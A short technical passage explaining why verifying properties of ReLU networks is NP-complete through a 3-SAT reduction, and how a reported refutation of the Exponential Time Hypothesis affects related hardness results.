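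### How hard is verification in general?

Deciding whether a ReLU network violates a property for some input is NP-complete. A violation is easy to confirm, because the activation pattern reduces the question to one linear program. To see why finding one is hard, take a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some assignment satisfies all of them. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 per variable, and let its output be the sum of two kinds of terms:

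- For each variable x, the term x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only if x is 0 or 1.
- For the clause "a or b or not c", the term ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is zero at such inputs only if the clause is true.

No term is ever negative, so the output can reach zero if and only if the formula has a solution. A verifier that could always prove or refute "the output is positive" in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

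Some published results went further by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. The network above has at most two neurons per variable and one per clause, so the hypothesis would have implied that verification takes time exponential in the number of neurons in the worst case. That argument no longer works because AI systems refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

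The refutation also affects *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), which used the hypothesis to conclude that simple enumeration is essentially optimal for several verification problems. The paper's underlying theorems still hold, including that these problems are W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. The counting problem studied by Stargalla and colleagues is also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. The implications of W[1]-hardness for running times depend on a separate assumption that the refutation does not settle.

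NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, and neither do the NEXP-completeness and undecidability results for closed loops. Whether P equals NP is still open. The refutation does not directly give a faster verifier, because translating a network into a 3-SAT formula requires many extra variables to represent the arithmetic on its weights.
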